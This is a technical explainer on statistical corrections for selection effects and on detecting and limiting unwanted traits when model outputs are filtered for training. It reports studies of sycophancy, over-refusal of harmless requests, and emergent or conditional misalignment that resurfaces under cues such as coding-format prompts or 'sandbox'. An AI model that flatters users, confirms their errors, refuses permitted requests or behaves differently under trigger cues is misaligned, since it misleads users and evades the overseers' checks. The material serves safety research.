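People often enter a study or a job because of something that nobody measured, such as an interviewer's impression or their own willingness to volunteer. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, tested a procedure for this situation that they had developed with John Hunter, now known as Case IV. It relies on reliability, the share of a measure's variance that isn't noise. Let R be a test's reliability in the unselected group and uX the u ratio of its observed scores. The u ratio of the true scores, meaning the scores without noise, is uT, where

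uT² = (uX² − (1 − R)) / R

The analyst next divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities in the selected group, then applies Case II with uT. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30, R and uX are both 0.8, and the outcome has a reliability of 0.7. Then uT is 0.74, the correlation without noise is 0.43 in the selected group, and the estimate for the unselected group is 0.54.

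Case IV assumes that the unknown selection variable is related to the outcome only through the test's true score. Le and Schmidt found that Case IV was more accurate than Case II even when this assumption did not hold. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013) objects that the assumption is untestable and may be hard to meet, and that earlier simulations underestimated the bias. These findings are compatible, since Case IV can be more accurate than Case II and still be badly wrong.

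The assumption is especially doubtful for model outputs. Suppose an outsider wants to correct the correlation between length and accuracy in a published set of hand-picked answers. Case IV assumes that the curators' choices are related to accuracy only through length, which is false if they checked whether the answers were right. Its range correction also reduces to Case II applied to length, because a program that counts words makes no random errors, so R is 1 and uT equals uX.

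Another method, Case V, uses the u ratios of both traits:

ρ = r·uX·uY ± √((1 − uX²)(1 − uY²))

This version ignores measurement error and follows from the indirect restriction formula. The sign is positive if both traits are related to the unknown selection variable in the same direction, and negative otherwise. An outsider could use this version if a developer had published each trait's spread in the pool but not the outputs or their scores.

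*Indirect Selection* applies both approaches to scores from American admissions tests. The correlation between SAT quantitative scores and ACT scores was 0.608 in the full group and 0.493 among people with SAT verbal scores above 600. The Case V formula gave a corrected correlation of 0.690. A correction that assumed the restriction affected ACT scores only through quantitative scores gave 0.570, which is closer to the full-group value. But that assumption is implausible because the ACT also tests English, so the better result may be luck. Without data from the full group, an analyst would have had little reason to choose 0.570 over 0.690.

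These methods all need at least one standard deviation from the unselected group. Tran's *Robustness of Two Formulas to Correct for Pearson Correlation* examines an alternative that uses only estimated variances. This alternative was less accurate than Thorndike's formula but still worthwhile in most simulated situations, with exceptions for some non-normal distributions.

### Correcting for noise

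Unreliable measurements also lower correlations, even without selection. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.8, human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30/√0.40, or about 0.47. The analyst needs repeated measurements to estimate the reliabilities and has to assume that the errors in the two measures are independent.

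Indirect selection on a trait also lowers the reliability of its measurements, because it reduces the real differences but not the noise. Le and Schmidt give the reliability in the selected set as 1 − (1 − R)/u², where R is the reliability in the pool. If a judge's ratings had a reliability of 0.8 in the pool and a u ratio of 0.60, their reliability among selected outputs would be only 0.44. Using the pool's reliability to correct a correlation from the selected set would therefore undercorrect it.

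Spearman's formula becomes unstable when the estimated reliabilities are low. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two scores for how hard images are for a model to learn, separately for 100 classes of images. In 70 classes, the correction gave impossible correlations, larger than 1 in magnitude, and the largest was about 24,000. They proved that the formula's mean squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs, because the formula divides by estimated reliabilities that can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

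Li and Ni propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds instead of their estimates. In simulations with 500 cases and true reliabilities of 0.2, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 cases, 87% of runs did not meet the condition for correcting, so the error was about the same as with no correction.

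They also found that two scores from the same training run shared some of their noise, with an error correlation of 0.28. In a simulation, shared noise of about that size raised the estimated correlation by 0.15. A judge that grades correctness and polish in a single response could introduce similar shared noise, and dividing by the reliabilities would magnify the resulting error. Grading the two traits in separate calls might avoid the problem.

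Other studies of language models have shown the same instability. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares correlations between psychological scales in people and in models. Its corrected results were sensitive to the reliabilities of very short scales, which were doubtful. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) corrects a correlation involving the accuracy of language-model judges. For a peer-review task with low reliability, one version of the correction gave values above 1 in 42% of resamples.

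The most informative test is Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which examines scores that give credit to each step of a language-model agent's attempt at a household task in a text-based simulator. The scores are meant to measure how much a step contributed to success or failure. To check them, Zhang returned to individual steps, replayed the original action three times, and tried each of four alternatives three times. The difference in success rates gave a noisy reference value for the step, so Zhang divided the within-attempt rank correlation between credit and reference by the square root of the reference's reliability.

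Zhang then preregistered a simulation to test this correction, with the rule that it would fail if its 95% upper bound fell below a true correlation of 0.30 in more than 5% of runs. This happened in 18.7% of 2,000 runs, and Zhang withdrew the corrected bound.

The failure is less clear-cut than it looks from the 18.7% figure. The simulation was set to produce correlations of 0.30, but they averaged 0.245 after it converted success probabilities into small counts. The bound was below the run's actual correlation in 5.0% of runs, which is exactly the limit. The uncorrected estimates averaged 0.127, so omitting the correction would also have given the wrong answer.

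The correction also introduced a selection effect. In the real data, the estimated reliability was zero or negative for 15 of 37 attempts, and the formula is undefined for these. Dropping them changed the median uncorrected correlation for one type of credit score from 0.019 to −0.018. Another attempt had a reliability so close to zero that its corrected correlation was around a million.

Zhang's simulation tested a correction for noise, not for range restriction, so it doesn't show that the corrections in Cases II to V would fail on model outputs. But those corrections also multiply an observed correlation by a factor that the analyst often has to estimate, and they can magnify errors in the same way.

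### Treating rejected outputs as missing data

Maximum likelihood estimation uses the test scores of every applicant and the grades of those admitted. It finds the means, variances and correlations that make the observed data most probable, usually assuming that the variables are normally distributed. For direct restriction, it estimates the spread of scores from all applicants and the regression of grades on scores from admitted students, then combines the two to give essentially the Case II estimate. Multiple imputation instead replaces each missing grade with a plausible random value, repeats this several times, and averages the results.

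Pfaffel and colleagues compared these methods in 5,000 simulated groups of 500 applicants for each type of restriction. The table shows the typical error in the estimated correlation, measured as a standard deviation.

| Share selected | Direct restriction, Case II | Indirect restriction, Case III | Indirect restriction, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
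| 50% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

For direct restriction, maximum likelihood was no more accurate than Case II. It did better for indirect restriction, probably because it also used the rejected applicants' scores on the test under study. Multiple imputation performed about as well as maximum likelihood.

Pfaffel and colleagues advise against correcting when fewer than 30% of applicants were selected. That would rule out best-of-4, which keeps 25% of samples, and best-of-16, which keeps about 6%. But the advice depends on the size of the group, since 10% of 500 applicants is 50 people. A developer who kept 10% of 50,000 outputs would have 5,000, and the random error would be about a tenth as large. A larger sample would not reduce errors caused by a curved relationship or uneven scatter.

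Another difficulty is that many traits developers care about are yes-or-no, such as whether an answer flatters the user. The probability of such a trait has to stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot follow a sloping straight line indefinitely. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that researchers had studied Thorndike's formulas widely for continuous outcomes, but not for yes-or-no ones.

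### Tests on real groups

Johnson and colleagues had a rare chance to test these corrections on real people. In 1947, researchers gave an intelligence test to almost every Scottish child born in 1936. A representative subsample of 1,208, the 6-Day Sample, took a second test, and their teachers rated their personalities. Other researchers traced this group at age 77, and 171 people completed the follow-up. Because the childhood records cover the whole subsample, Johnson and colleagues could correct the correlations among those 171 and compare them with the correlations among all 1,208.

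None of the methods reproduced the full-sample correlations well, though maximum likelihood tended to come closest. The corrected correlations were sometimes too high and sometimes too low with one intelligence test, and always too low with the other. The standard deviation of this second test had hardly changed, even though follow-up participants had scored considerably higher as children. Because the formulas use the change in standard deviation to measure restriction, they made little correction.

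Johnson and colleagues attribute the failures to departures from the bell curve small enough that researchers would normally ignore them. The two tests correlated at 0.80, but one was slightly skewed toward high scores and the other toward low ones. Chance may also have contributed, since a correlation among 171 people typically varies by about 0.07 between samples. The researchers also could not confirm that participation depended only on what they had measured.

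To see whether such failures were typical, they simulated selection on IQ using 42 cognitive tests taken by 436 people in a study of twins raised apart. About two-thirds of the correlations they examined were stronger in the selected groups than in the full group. Case II made little difference, and Case IV usually overestimated the true correlation, sometimes badly. Case V failed more than half the time, mainly because some standard deviations had increased, which makes the square root undefined. Maximum likelihood was slightly better than Case II overall.

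Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, object more broadly that researchers rarely test the assumptions behind these corrections. They cite Frederic Lord's 1960 analysis of test scores, which found that as ability rose, errors became larger among low scorers and smaller among high scorers, as one would expect on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. A judge that grades answers from 0 to 10 uses such a scale, and its errors probably vary in a similar way.

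Personnel psychologists disagree about a more basic input, the u ratio. According to *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, none of the validity studies in the database for one widely used aptitude test reported the standard deviation among applicants, so Hunter had to estimate it. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* objects that a legitimate correction requires accurate variances for all applicants, which few studies report.

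In 2022 Sackett and three coauthors argued that researchers had been overcorrecting for range restriction. Many studies test people who already hold the job and were hired without the test, so their scores may be only slightly restricted. Meta-analyses had corrected these studies with u ratios from studies of applicants. Their revised estimate for the validity of general mental ability tests was 0.31, compared with the widely cited 0.51. Critics replied that current employees can also be a heavily restricted group, so leaving their correlations uncorrected would underestimate validity. An analyst of model outputs could make a similar mistake by borrowing a u ratio from a different reward model or set of prompts.

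Pfaffel and colleagues warn about strict selection, but they still think that leaving out the correction is more likely to lead to a wrong conclusion than making it. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recalls that the psychologist Cyril Burt long ago identified a "time-honoured fallacy", judging an examination by how well it ranks the people it selected.

### Measuring the pool directly

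A model developer knows the selection rule and can usually avoid choosing a correction by keeping the rejected outputs. The developer can then calculate the correlation between length and accuracy from the whole pool, without assumptions about linearity or missing data.

A developer who deleted the rejected outputs but kept the model can produce an equivalent pool by sampling the same prompts again. An outsider can do this too if the model is public and the developer has published the prompts and sampling settings.

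A more common obstacle is the cost of human ratings. A developer may have reward-model scores for 100,000 outputs but human ratings only for the selected ones. This is almost exactly the position of a university that has admission scores for all applicants but grades only for those it admits. Schonemann and Heene propose that universities admit a random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, which would make corrections unnecessary. This would be controversial at a university, but a developer would only need human ratings for a random sample of the pool.

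Ratings of randomly chosen people are also more informative than the same number of ratings of top scorers. In Pfaffel and colleagues' simulation of direct restriction, the 50 highest scorers among 500 applicants gave a typical error of 0.24 after correction, whereas 50 applicants chosen at random would have given an error of about 0.10 without correction.

Correction is still useful when nobody can recover the pool. For example, an outsider may have only a published set of selected answers from an unreleased model, or a developer may have kept human ratings of the selected outputs but not the model or the rejected outputs.

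### Reweighting the selected outputs

Inverse-probability weighting can estimate the pool's averages and correlations from selected outputs without assuming linear relationships. It weights each selected output by one divided by its chance of selection, so an output with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar outputs that were probably discarded.

In the flattery example, 420 of 1,000 outputs pass the filter, including 60 that flatter the user. Suppose the developer also saves a random tenth of the 580 failures for analysis. These 58 outputs would include about 4 flattering ones. Counting each saved failure ten times gives an estimate of 60 + 40 = 100 flattering outputs out of 1,000, which matches the pool's true rate of 10%. Sampling error in this estimate would typically be about 1.8 percentage points.

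Best-of-n is much harder to reverse in this way. It makes an output n × Fⁿ⁻¹ times as common, where F is the output's quantile in the pool's scores, so the weight has to be

1 / (n × Fⁿ⁻¹)

With n = 4, a winner from the middle of the pool has a weight of 2, one from the 10th percentile has a weight of 250, and one from the 1st percentile has a weight of 250,000. Outputs from the bottom tenth win once in 10,000 runs. A sample of 1,000 winners would usually include none of them, so the estimate would leave out a tenth of the pool. Occasionally one would appear and count for at least a quarter of the total.

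The weights average exactly 1 among the winners, so the method is correct on average. But the average of their squares is

∫ 1/(n × Fⁿ⁻¹) dF, with F running from 0 to 1

which is infinite for any n of 2 or more. The variance of the weights is therefore infinite, and the estimates are unstable unless the trait disappears at the bottom of the score range. A real model has a limited number of possible answers to a prompt, which makes the variance finite but often still enormous.

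The analyst can limit the problem by ignoring the lowest scores, but the estimated averages then cover only part of the pool. For the top 80% of the pool, 1,000 winners of best-of-4 are about as informative as 213 random outputs. With best-of-16, 1,000 winners are about as informative as 3 random outputs, even if the estimate covers only the top half.

The weights also require F. If the losing scores were not kept, the analyst can estimate F from repeated runs of best-of-n on the same prompt. The share of winners that score below a given value is Fⁿ, so its nth root is F. With only one winner per prompt, the analyst has to assume that all the prompts have the same distribution of scores.

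A hard cut-off excludes every output below the threshold, and reweighting the selected outputs cannot represent the excluded ones. Estimating a value for the whole pool therefore requires a formula that extrapolates, such as Thorndike's, and the extrapolation cannot be checked against the selected data alone.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the developer kept the top half of the scores. Suppose also that human ratings rise with the score in that half exactly as Case II assumes, but don't depend on the score among the rejected answers. The selected answers would still show a correlation of 0.33, and Case II would still correct it to 0.50, but the true correlation in the pool would be only 0.27, much closer to the uncorrected figure. The developer could discover this by rating a few dozen rejected answers, but not by analyzing only the selected ones.

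Even a perfect correction changes only the analyst's estimate, because the model still trains on the selected set. Using the inverse weights during training would change the model, but full weighting would in effect restore the original pool, removing the gain in quality along with the unwanted changes.

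## Detecting and limiting incidental traits

A developer who has saved the whole pool of outputs can check for incidental traits before training, while the selection is still easy to change. The developer first draws random outputs from the pool and the selected set, hides which set each came from, and has people or a language model label them for traits such as flattery, hedging and refusal. A program can measure length and formatting on every output.

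Small shifts take many labels to detect. The table shows how many labels each of two separate samples needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate in the pool | Rate in the selected set | Labels per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 910 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |
| 50% | 53% | 4,350 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

For a pass/fail filter, the developer needs fewer labels if they draw a single random sample from the pool and compare the outputs that pass with those that fail. In the flattery example, 14.3% of passing outputs flatter the user, against 6.9% of failing ones. Detecting this wider gap takes about 580 labels, compared with 1,820 for two separate samples. For best-of-n, the developer can label every answer to each sampled prompt and compare the winner with the average of its group, which cancels out differences between prompts.

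Labeling errors increase the number of labels needed. If a labeler catches 80% of flattering outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the others, true rates of 10% and 14.3% appear as 17% and 20%. Detecting the difference then requires about 2,600 labeled outputs in each sample.

Language models also make errors that depend on the content. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine models rate social media comments for hatefulness, on a scale calibrated with human ratings. In 82 of the 126 pairings of a model with one of 14 target groups, the model was significantly stricter or more lenient on comments about that group than its overall tendency would predict. Reversing the order of the questions also significantly changed the ratings of four models. On the question about violence, the models agreed closely with one another but did not use the five answer categories in a consistent order,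 so agreement among labelers doesn't show that a scale works.

An audit should therefore use the same labeler, wording and question order for both samples. Even then, if selection changes the mix of topics and the labeler is stricter on some topics than others, the labels can show a shift in a trait that has not changed.

### From labels to a trained model

The developer next divides each trait's selection differential by the trait's standard deviation in the pool to get a standardized selection differential. For flattery, this is 4.3 points divided by 30, or 0.14. Dividing 0.14 by the pass/fail verdict's standardized differential, 1.18, gives 0.12, the correlation between flattery and passing in the pool. The developer can use these figures to compare flattery with length or any other trait.

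Testing 40 traits at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms even if selection had changed nothing. Zeng and colleagues guard against this by controlling the expected share of false findings across the eight behaviors they test. Opposite shifts within and between prompts can also offset each other in the overall differential, so the developer should calculate the within-prompt and between-prompt differentials separately.

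Comparing the trait correlation matrices of the pool and the selected set can reveal trade-offs that the averages don't show. Twenty traits have 190 correlations, and detecting a change in one of them from 0 to −0.1 takes about 1,570 labeled outputs from each set. The comparison covers only pairs of traits, so it would miss a change that appears only when three traits occur together.

Africa and Mani proposed plotting how common a trait is at each score rank among answers to the same prompt. The plot shows how the effect of best-of-n selection on the trait would vary with n, and it reveals traits that are most common at middling scores. Best-of-16 takes 81% of its winners from the top tenth of the ranking, but a random sample of answers contains few from that tenth, so it is better to label equal numbers from every tenth. With 200 labels in each, an estimated rate of 10% has a margin of error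 of about 4 points.

Because none of these checks shows what a model will learn, the developer has to train one model on the selected set and another on a random subset, with the controls described earlier, and test both for the same traits. Zeng and colleagues add a control for topic. If a selector favors coding examples, they also compare its selections with a random subset that has the same share of them. Soubki and colleagues advise tracking unwanted traits throughout training, not only in the final model.

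Researchers can make some comparisons between models without labeling the models' answers. For each prompt, Zeng and colleagues compare the log-probabilities of standard refusal openings and standard answer openings. Measuring the difference on both harmful and harmless prompts shows whether a model has become more likely to refuse everything or has changed which requests it refuses.

All these tests can miss a trait that nobody thought to measure, including the hidden preferences in subliminal learning.

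### A biased score or a trait that good answers share

If flattering answers pass more often, the checker may favor flattery, or those answers may be better. Test developers face the same question when one group of people does better than another on a test item. *Three Generations of DIF Analyses* (Zumbo, 2007) defines differential item functioning (DIF) as occurring when people from one group answer an item correctly more often than equally knowledgeable people from another. Test developers distinguish item impact, which reflects a real difference in the ability being tested, from item bias, which comes from an irrelevant feature of the item.

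To apply this to model outputs, the developer compares outputs of similar quality with and without a trait. The quality ratings must come from a source other than the score being examined. The table shows two ways in which 60% of flattering answers and 40% of the others could pass.

| Independently rated quality | Other answers that pass | Flattering answers that pass, fair checker | Flattering answers that pass, biased checker |
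|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 252 of 360 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Poor | 108 of 540 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| All | 360 of 900 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Flattering answers make up 14.3% of the selected set in both cases, so a selection differential cannot distinguish the fair checker from the biased one. The fair checker passes flattering answers more often only because more of them are good, while the biased checker passes them more often at each level of quality.

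Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, describe a way to combine the levels into one number. At each level, let a and b be the numbers of flattering answers that pass and fail, c and d the same numbers for other answers, and N the total. The combined odds ratio is

Σ(ad/N) / Σ(bc/N)

The odds ratio is 1 for the fair checker and 3 for the biased one, so among answers of the same quality, flattery triples the odds of passing the biased checker. According to Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, the Educational Testing Service (ETS) classes an item as showing moderate to large differential item functioning (DIF) if the logarithm of this ratio is at least 0.64 and significantly above 0.43. The biased checker's log ratio is 1.10, with a standard error of about 0.25, so it meets both conditions.

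The procedure assumes that the trait has the same effect on the odds at every level of quality. Logistic regression can test this assumption by predicting the verdict from quality, the trait and the product of the two. Ordinary regression can do the same for a graded reward. A large coefficient on the product would mean that the trait's effect varies with quality. For example, flattery might help poor answers more than good ones.

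Matching on noisy ratings can make a fair checker look biased. *Type I Error Inflation for Detecting DIF in the Presence of Impact* (DeMars, 2010) explains that people with the same observed score may differ in true proficiency, which can lead to false findings when the groups truly differ. Suppose raters misjudge 20% of the answers in the table. Among answers they call poor, the fair checker now appears to pass 45% of the flattering ones and 27% of the others, because more of the flattering ones are misjudged good answers. The combined odds ratio rises from 1 to 1.76. Averaging several ratings of each answer would reduce this error.

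A quality judge that favors flattery causes the opposite problem by making a biased checker look fair. Test developers can reduce a similar problem by dropping suspect items from the total score used for matching. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that this improves detection when most of the bias runs in one direction but can worsen it when biases are balanced. It also found that the ETS rule for moderate to large differential item functioning (DIF) often misses real cases, even in large samples. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* concludes that when a test flags only about 5% of items, many of those flags may be errors, and supports having people review the flagged items.

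Zumbo warns that most such analyses are observational, so they can't establish that the trait caused the difference. A developer can run an experiment instead. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes edits that add a few explanatory phrases, a plausible citation or some scholarly terms to an answer and leave the rest unchanged. If an edit raises the score without improving the answer, the judge is biased toward that feature. The experiment tests only the edits someone thought to make, and an added explanation may help some readers, so a higher score isn't always a sign of bias.

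The cause matters when the developer decides what to remove. If the developer discards 20 of the 60 selected flattering answers at random, flattery returns to 10%. With the biased checker, this raises the share of good answers in the selected set slightly, from 68.6% to 69.0%. With the fair checker, it lowers the share from 73.3% to 72.3%. A developer might accept that loss because flattery is unwanted in itself, but would have little reason to remove a trait such as showing the steps of a calculation.

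### Adjusting the score

The most direct way to correct a biased score is to subtract the trait's contribution. The earlier reward model's score is 0.6 × quality + 0.5 × length + noise. If length now has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, regressing the score on both quality and length gives a coefficient of 0.5 for length, which is the bias. Regressing it on length alone gives 0.68, because longer answers also tend to be better.

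Selecting the best of 16 outputs by the original score raises quality by about 1.2 standard deviations and length by 1.1. Subtracting 0.5 × length from the score leaves the gain in quality almost unchanged and reduces the rise in length to 0.4, which remains because good answers are longer. Subtracting 0.68 × length stops the rise entirely but reduces the gain in quality to 1.1. The developer can calculate the 0.68 penalty from the scores and lengths alone, but needs independent quality ratings to find the 0.5 penalty, which removes only the score's bias toward length.

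Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar change for reinforcement learning, though they did not test it:

new reward = task reward − λ × unwanted trait

A larger λ penalizes the trait more, and if λ is too large, the trait falls below its original level. The penalty also depends on a detector, which will miss some cases. If a detector catches 80% of flattering outputs and the developer rejects all of those, flattery in the example falls to 12 of 372 selected outputs, or 3.2%. But the detector missed all 12, and flattery that it misses made up only 2% of the pool, so selection still increased its share. Repeated training could therefore teach the model to flatter in ways that the detector does not recognize.

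### Selecting within groups and matching averages

Stratified selection compares outputs that have an incidental trait, such as flattery, only with each other, and does the same for outputs that lack it. For a pass/fail filter, the developer can draw passing outputs from the flattering and non-flattering groups in the proportions those groups had before filtering. For best-of-n, the developer can pick one of the n samples at random, note whether it is flattering, and keep the highest-scoring sample that is the same in that respect. The selected answer is then exactly as likely to be flattering as a random one.

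Comparing samples only within trait groups weakens selection, because each answer is chosen from fewer samples. If a trait occurs in 10% of outputs and is unrelated to the score, the average score of the selected answer with four samples falls from 1.03 to 0.89 standard deviations above the mean. For a trait in half the outputs, it falls to 0.66. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of traits, since ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups.

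Zeng and colleagues' alignment-aware selection handles many traits at once by penalizing differences in their averages. It chooses a set S that maximizes

sum of scores + λ × coverage − ρ × |average traits of S − average traits of the pool|²

The coverage term rewards variety, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the pool's averages. There is no penalty when ρ is 0, and when ρ is very large the method matches those averages as closely as it can. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so the method adds one example at a time, lowering the value of examples with traits that are already too common in the set and raising the value of those with traits that are too rare.

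The table compares the method with random and quality-based selection when each kept 10% of the data.

| | Random | Quality-based | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 67.9 | 71.6 | 71.4 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 184 | 207 | 190 |
| Sycophancy errors (%) | 24.7 | 26.8 | 25.2 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | 9.6 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of harmful requests (%) | 81.2 | 85.1 | 81.9 |

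Alignment-aware selection kept nearly all of the gain in task score and removed most of the side effects. It also removed most of the improvement in refusing harmful requests, because it penalizes any shift from the pool's average, whether wanted or not. A developer could avoid this by setting a different target for that trait.

Zeng and colleagues also added each constraint separately to quality-based selection. Balancing topics reduced their measure of change in answer length only from 12.3 to 10.8, while balancing style reduced it to 4.4. Choosing a wide range of topics is therefore a poor substitute for labeling the traits. The tests mostly measured behaviors related to the traits that the method had balanced, so they provide little evidence about unlabeled traits.

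Selection can change how traits relate to each other even when each trait's average is the same in the selected set as in the pool. The table shows an invented example of 100 outputs from each.

| | Pool | Selected set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | 40 | 30 |
| Harmful request, answered | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless request, refused | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless request, answered | 40 | 30 |

In both columns, half the requests are harmful and half the outputs are refusals, so a penalty on changes in these two averages would be zero. But the correlation between harm and refusal has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2. A model that learned the selected set exactly would refuse 60% of harmful requests instead of 80%, and 40% of harmless ones instead of 20%.

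The developer could prevent this by also matching how often the two traits occur together. That is practical for a few important pairs, but matching all 190 pairs among 20 traits would take many more labels and leave less freedom to select on quality.

### Softening best-of-n

A gentler selection rule can preserve some correlations without trait labels. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks one of n samples using the choice rule from Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, but adds an adjustable setting λ. The probability of picking a sample with reward r is proportional to e^(r/λ). The rule becomes ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero and approaches a random draw from the pool as λ grows.

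With many samples, soft best-of-n approaches the original distribution reweighted by e^(r/λ). If the reward r is the sum of correctness and polish, this weight is a product of one factor for each trait, so traits that were independent in the pool stay independent. Ordinary best-of-4 would instead give them a correlation of −0.34.

Soft best-of-n does less to limit shifts in averages. In the bell-curve case, a given gain in the score brings the same shift in a correlated trait under either rule. Increasing λ reduces the shift in the trait only by reducing the gain in the score.

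A softer rule also takes more computing. With four samples, no value of λ can beat the average score of best-of-4, so a developer who wants the same gain has to draw more samples. The paper proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples, the divergence from the ideal distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 16 samples, this bound is 0.09 nats when λ is 0.5, but about 344 nats when λ is 0.1, which is too loose to be useful. The correlations are therefore safest when selection is mild or the number of samples is large.

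### Naming the trait during training

Inoculation prompting alters the training prompts but leaves the selected answers unchanged. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tune the model with it, and remove it when the model is in use.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the Spanish instruction only to the prompts with Spanish answers produced a model that replied in French. To limit flattery, a developer could similarly add an instruction to flatter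 the user to only those prompts whose selected answers contain flattery.

Tan and colleagues think inoculation works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. In support of this, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the trait had little effect. They also trained another model to associate the name Bob with Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish.

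Inoculation requires someone to identify the trait first. It can also affect other traits. The instruction about Spanish also weakened the learning of capitalization in GPT-4.1, but not in a smaller Qwen model. These tests used traits that appeared in half or all of the training answers, so they don't show how well inoculation would prevent a rise of a few points.

An inoculated model can still show the trait when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this on a model's own filtered answers. They instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods. They kept only confident wrong answers, and also discarded any that contained a word beginning with "a" so that the data would differ from the model's normal output. They then trained the model on these answers with the same instruction.

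When later given that instruction with unrelated questions, the model trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the model trained on another model's answers. Two similar instructions, one harmless and one with the opposite meaning, produced no misaligned answers in the model trained on its own answers. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 in a related test, but not Qwen3-32B.

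*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a variant that uses an invented token as the warning. Cues such as "sandbox" or "simulation" in the prompt raised misalignment on both sets of test questions. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the model with the training instruction, paraphrases of it and its opposite.

### Holding other behavior in place

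A divergence penalty limits how far training can change the model on a separate set of prompts. The developer collects some examples of good behavior, called alignment data, and minimizes

task loss + β × divergence from the starting model on the alignment data

The model can then learn freely from the selected set as long as its answers to the alignment prompts stay close to what they were before. Mixing reference data into training, by contrast, rewards the model for reproducing particular answers.

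*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared this penalty with six other methods. In one experiment, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. As with Africa and Mani's sycophantic models, users in the training data proposed only correct answers, and the model confirmed them. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began confirming users' mistakes about mathematics, capital cities and medicine.

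This is a form of range restriction. The user was right in every example, so the data did not distinguish agreeing with users from agreeing with correct statements. A filter that kept only conversations in which the model rightly agreed with the user would have the same flaw.

The alignment data were conversations in which the model corrected users about capital cities. The divergence penalty gave promising results, but removing the part of each training step that would affect performance on the alignment data gave the best balance of mathematical skill and resistance to sycophancy. The results varied widely across six seeds, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

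In their other experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects. Mixing in about 300 examples of good behavior did not help. Giving those examples more weight helped, but weakened what the model learned from the main task. The divergence penalty was one of the two methods that best balanced these two goals, but there was still a trade-off.

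In the sycophancy experiment, only alignment data about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about them, so a developer choosing alignment data needs to know roughly where an unwanted trait will appear. The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults. If that model already flatters 10% of users, staying close to it will not lower that rate.

### After training

Further training can suppress a trait that selection has strengthened, but it may leave the trait in place for some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%.

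Mixing the two kinds of data in a single training run hid much more of the misalignment. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 25% when the coding prompt was used. Both experiments began with a much stronger fault than a small rise in flattery, but they show why tests after corrective training should include prompts that resemble the original training data.

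Reweighting the old data affects only later training steps, so even an example whose weight is set to zero keeps its earlier effect on the model's parameters. A developer who kept the starting model can return to it and train again on a better selection. Otherwise, the developer can only train the current model further, for instance on random outputs from the original pool, which would also lose some of the quality gain.
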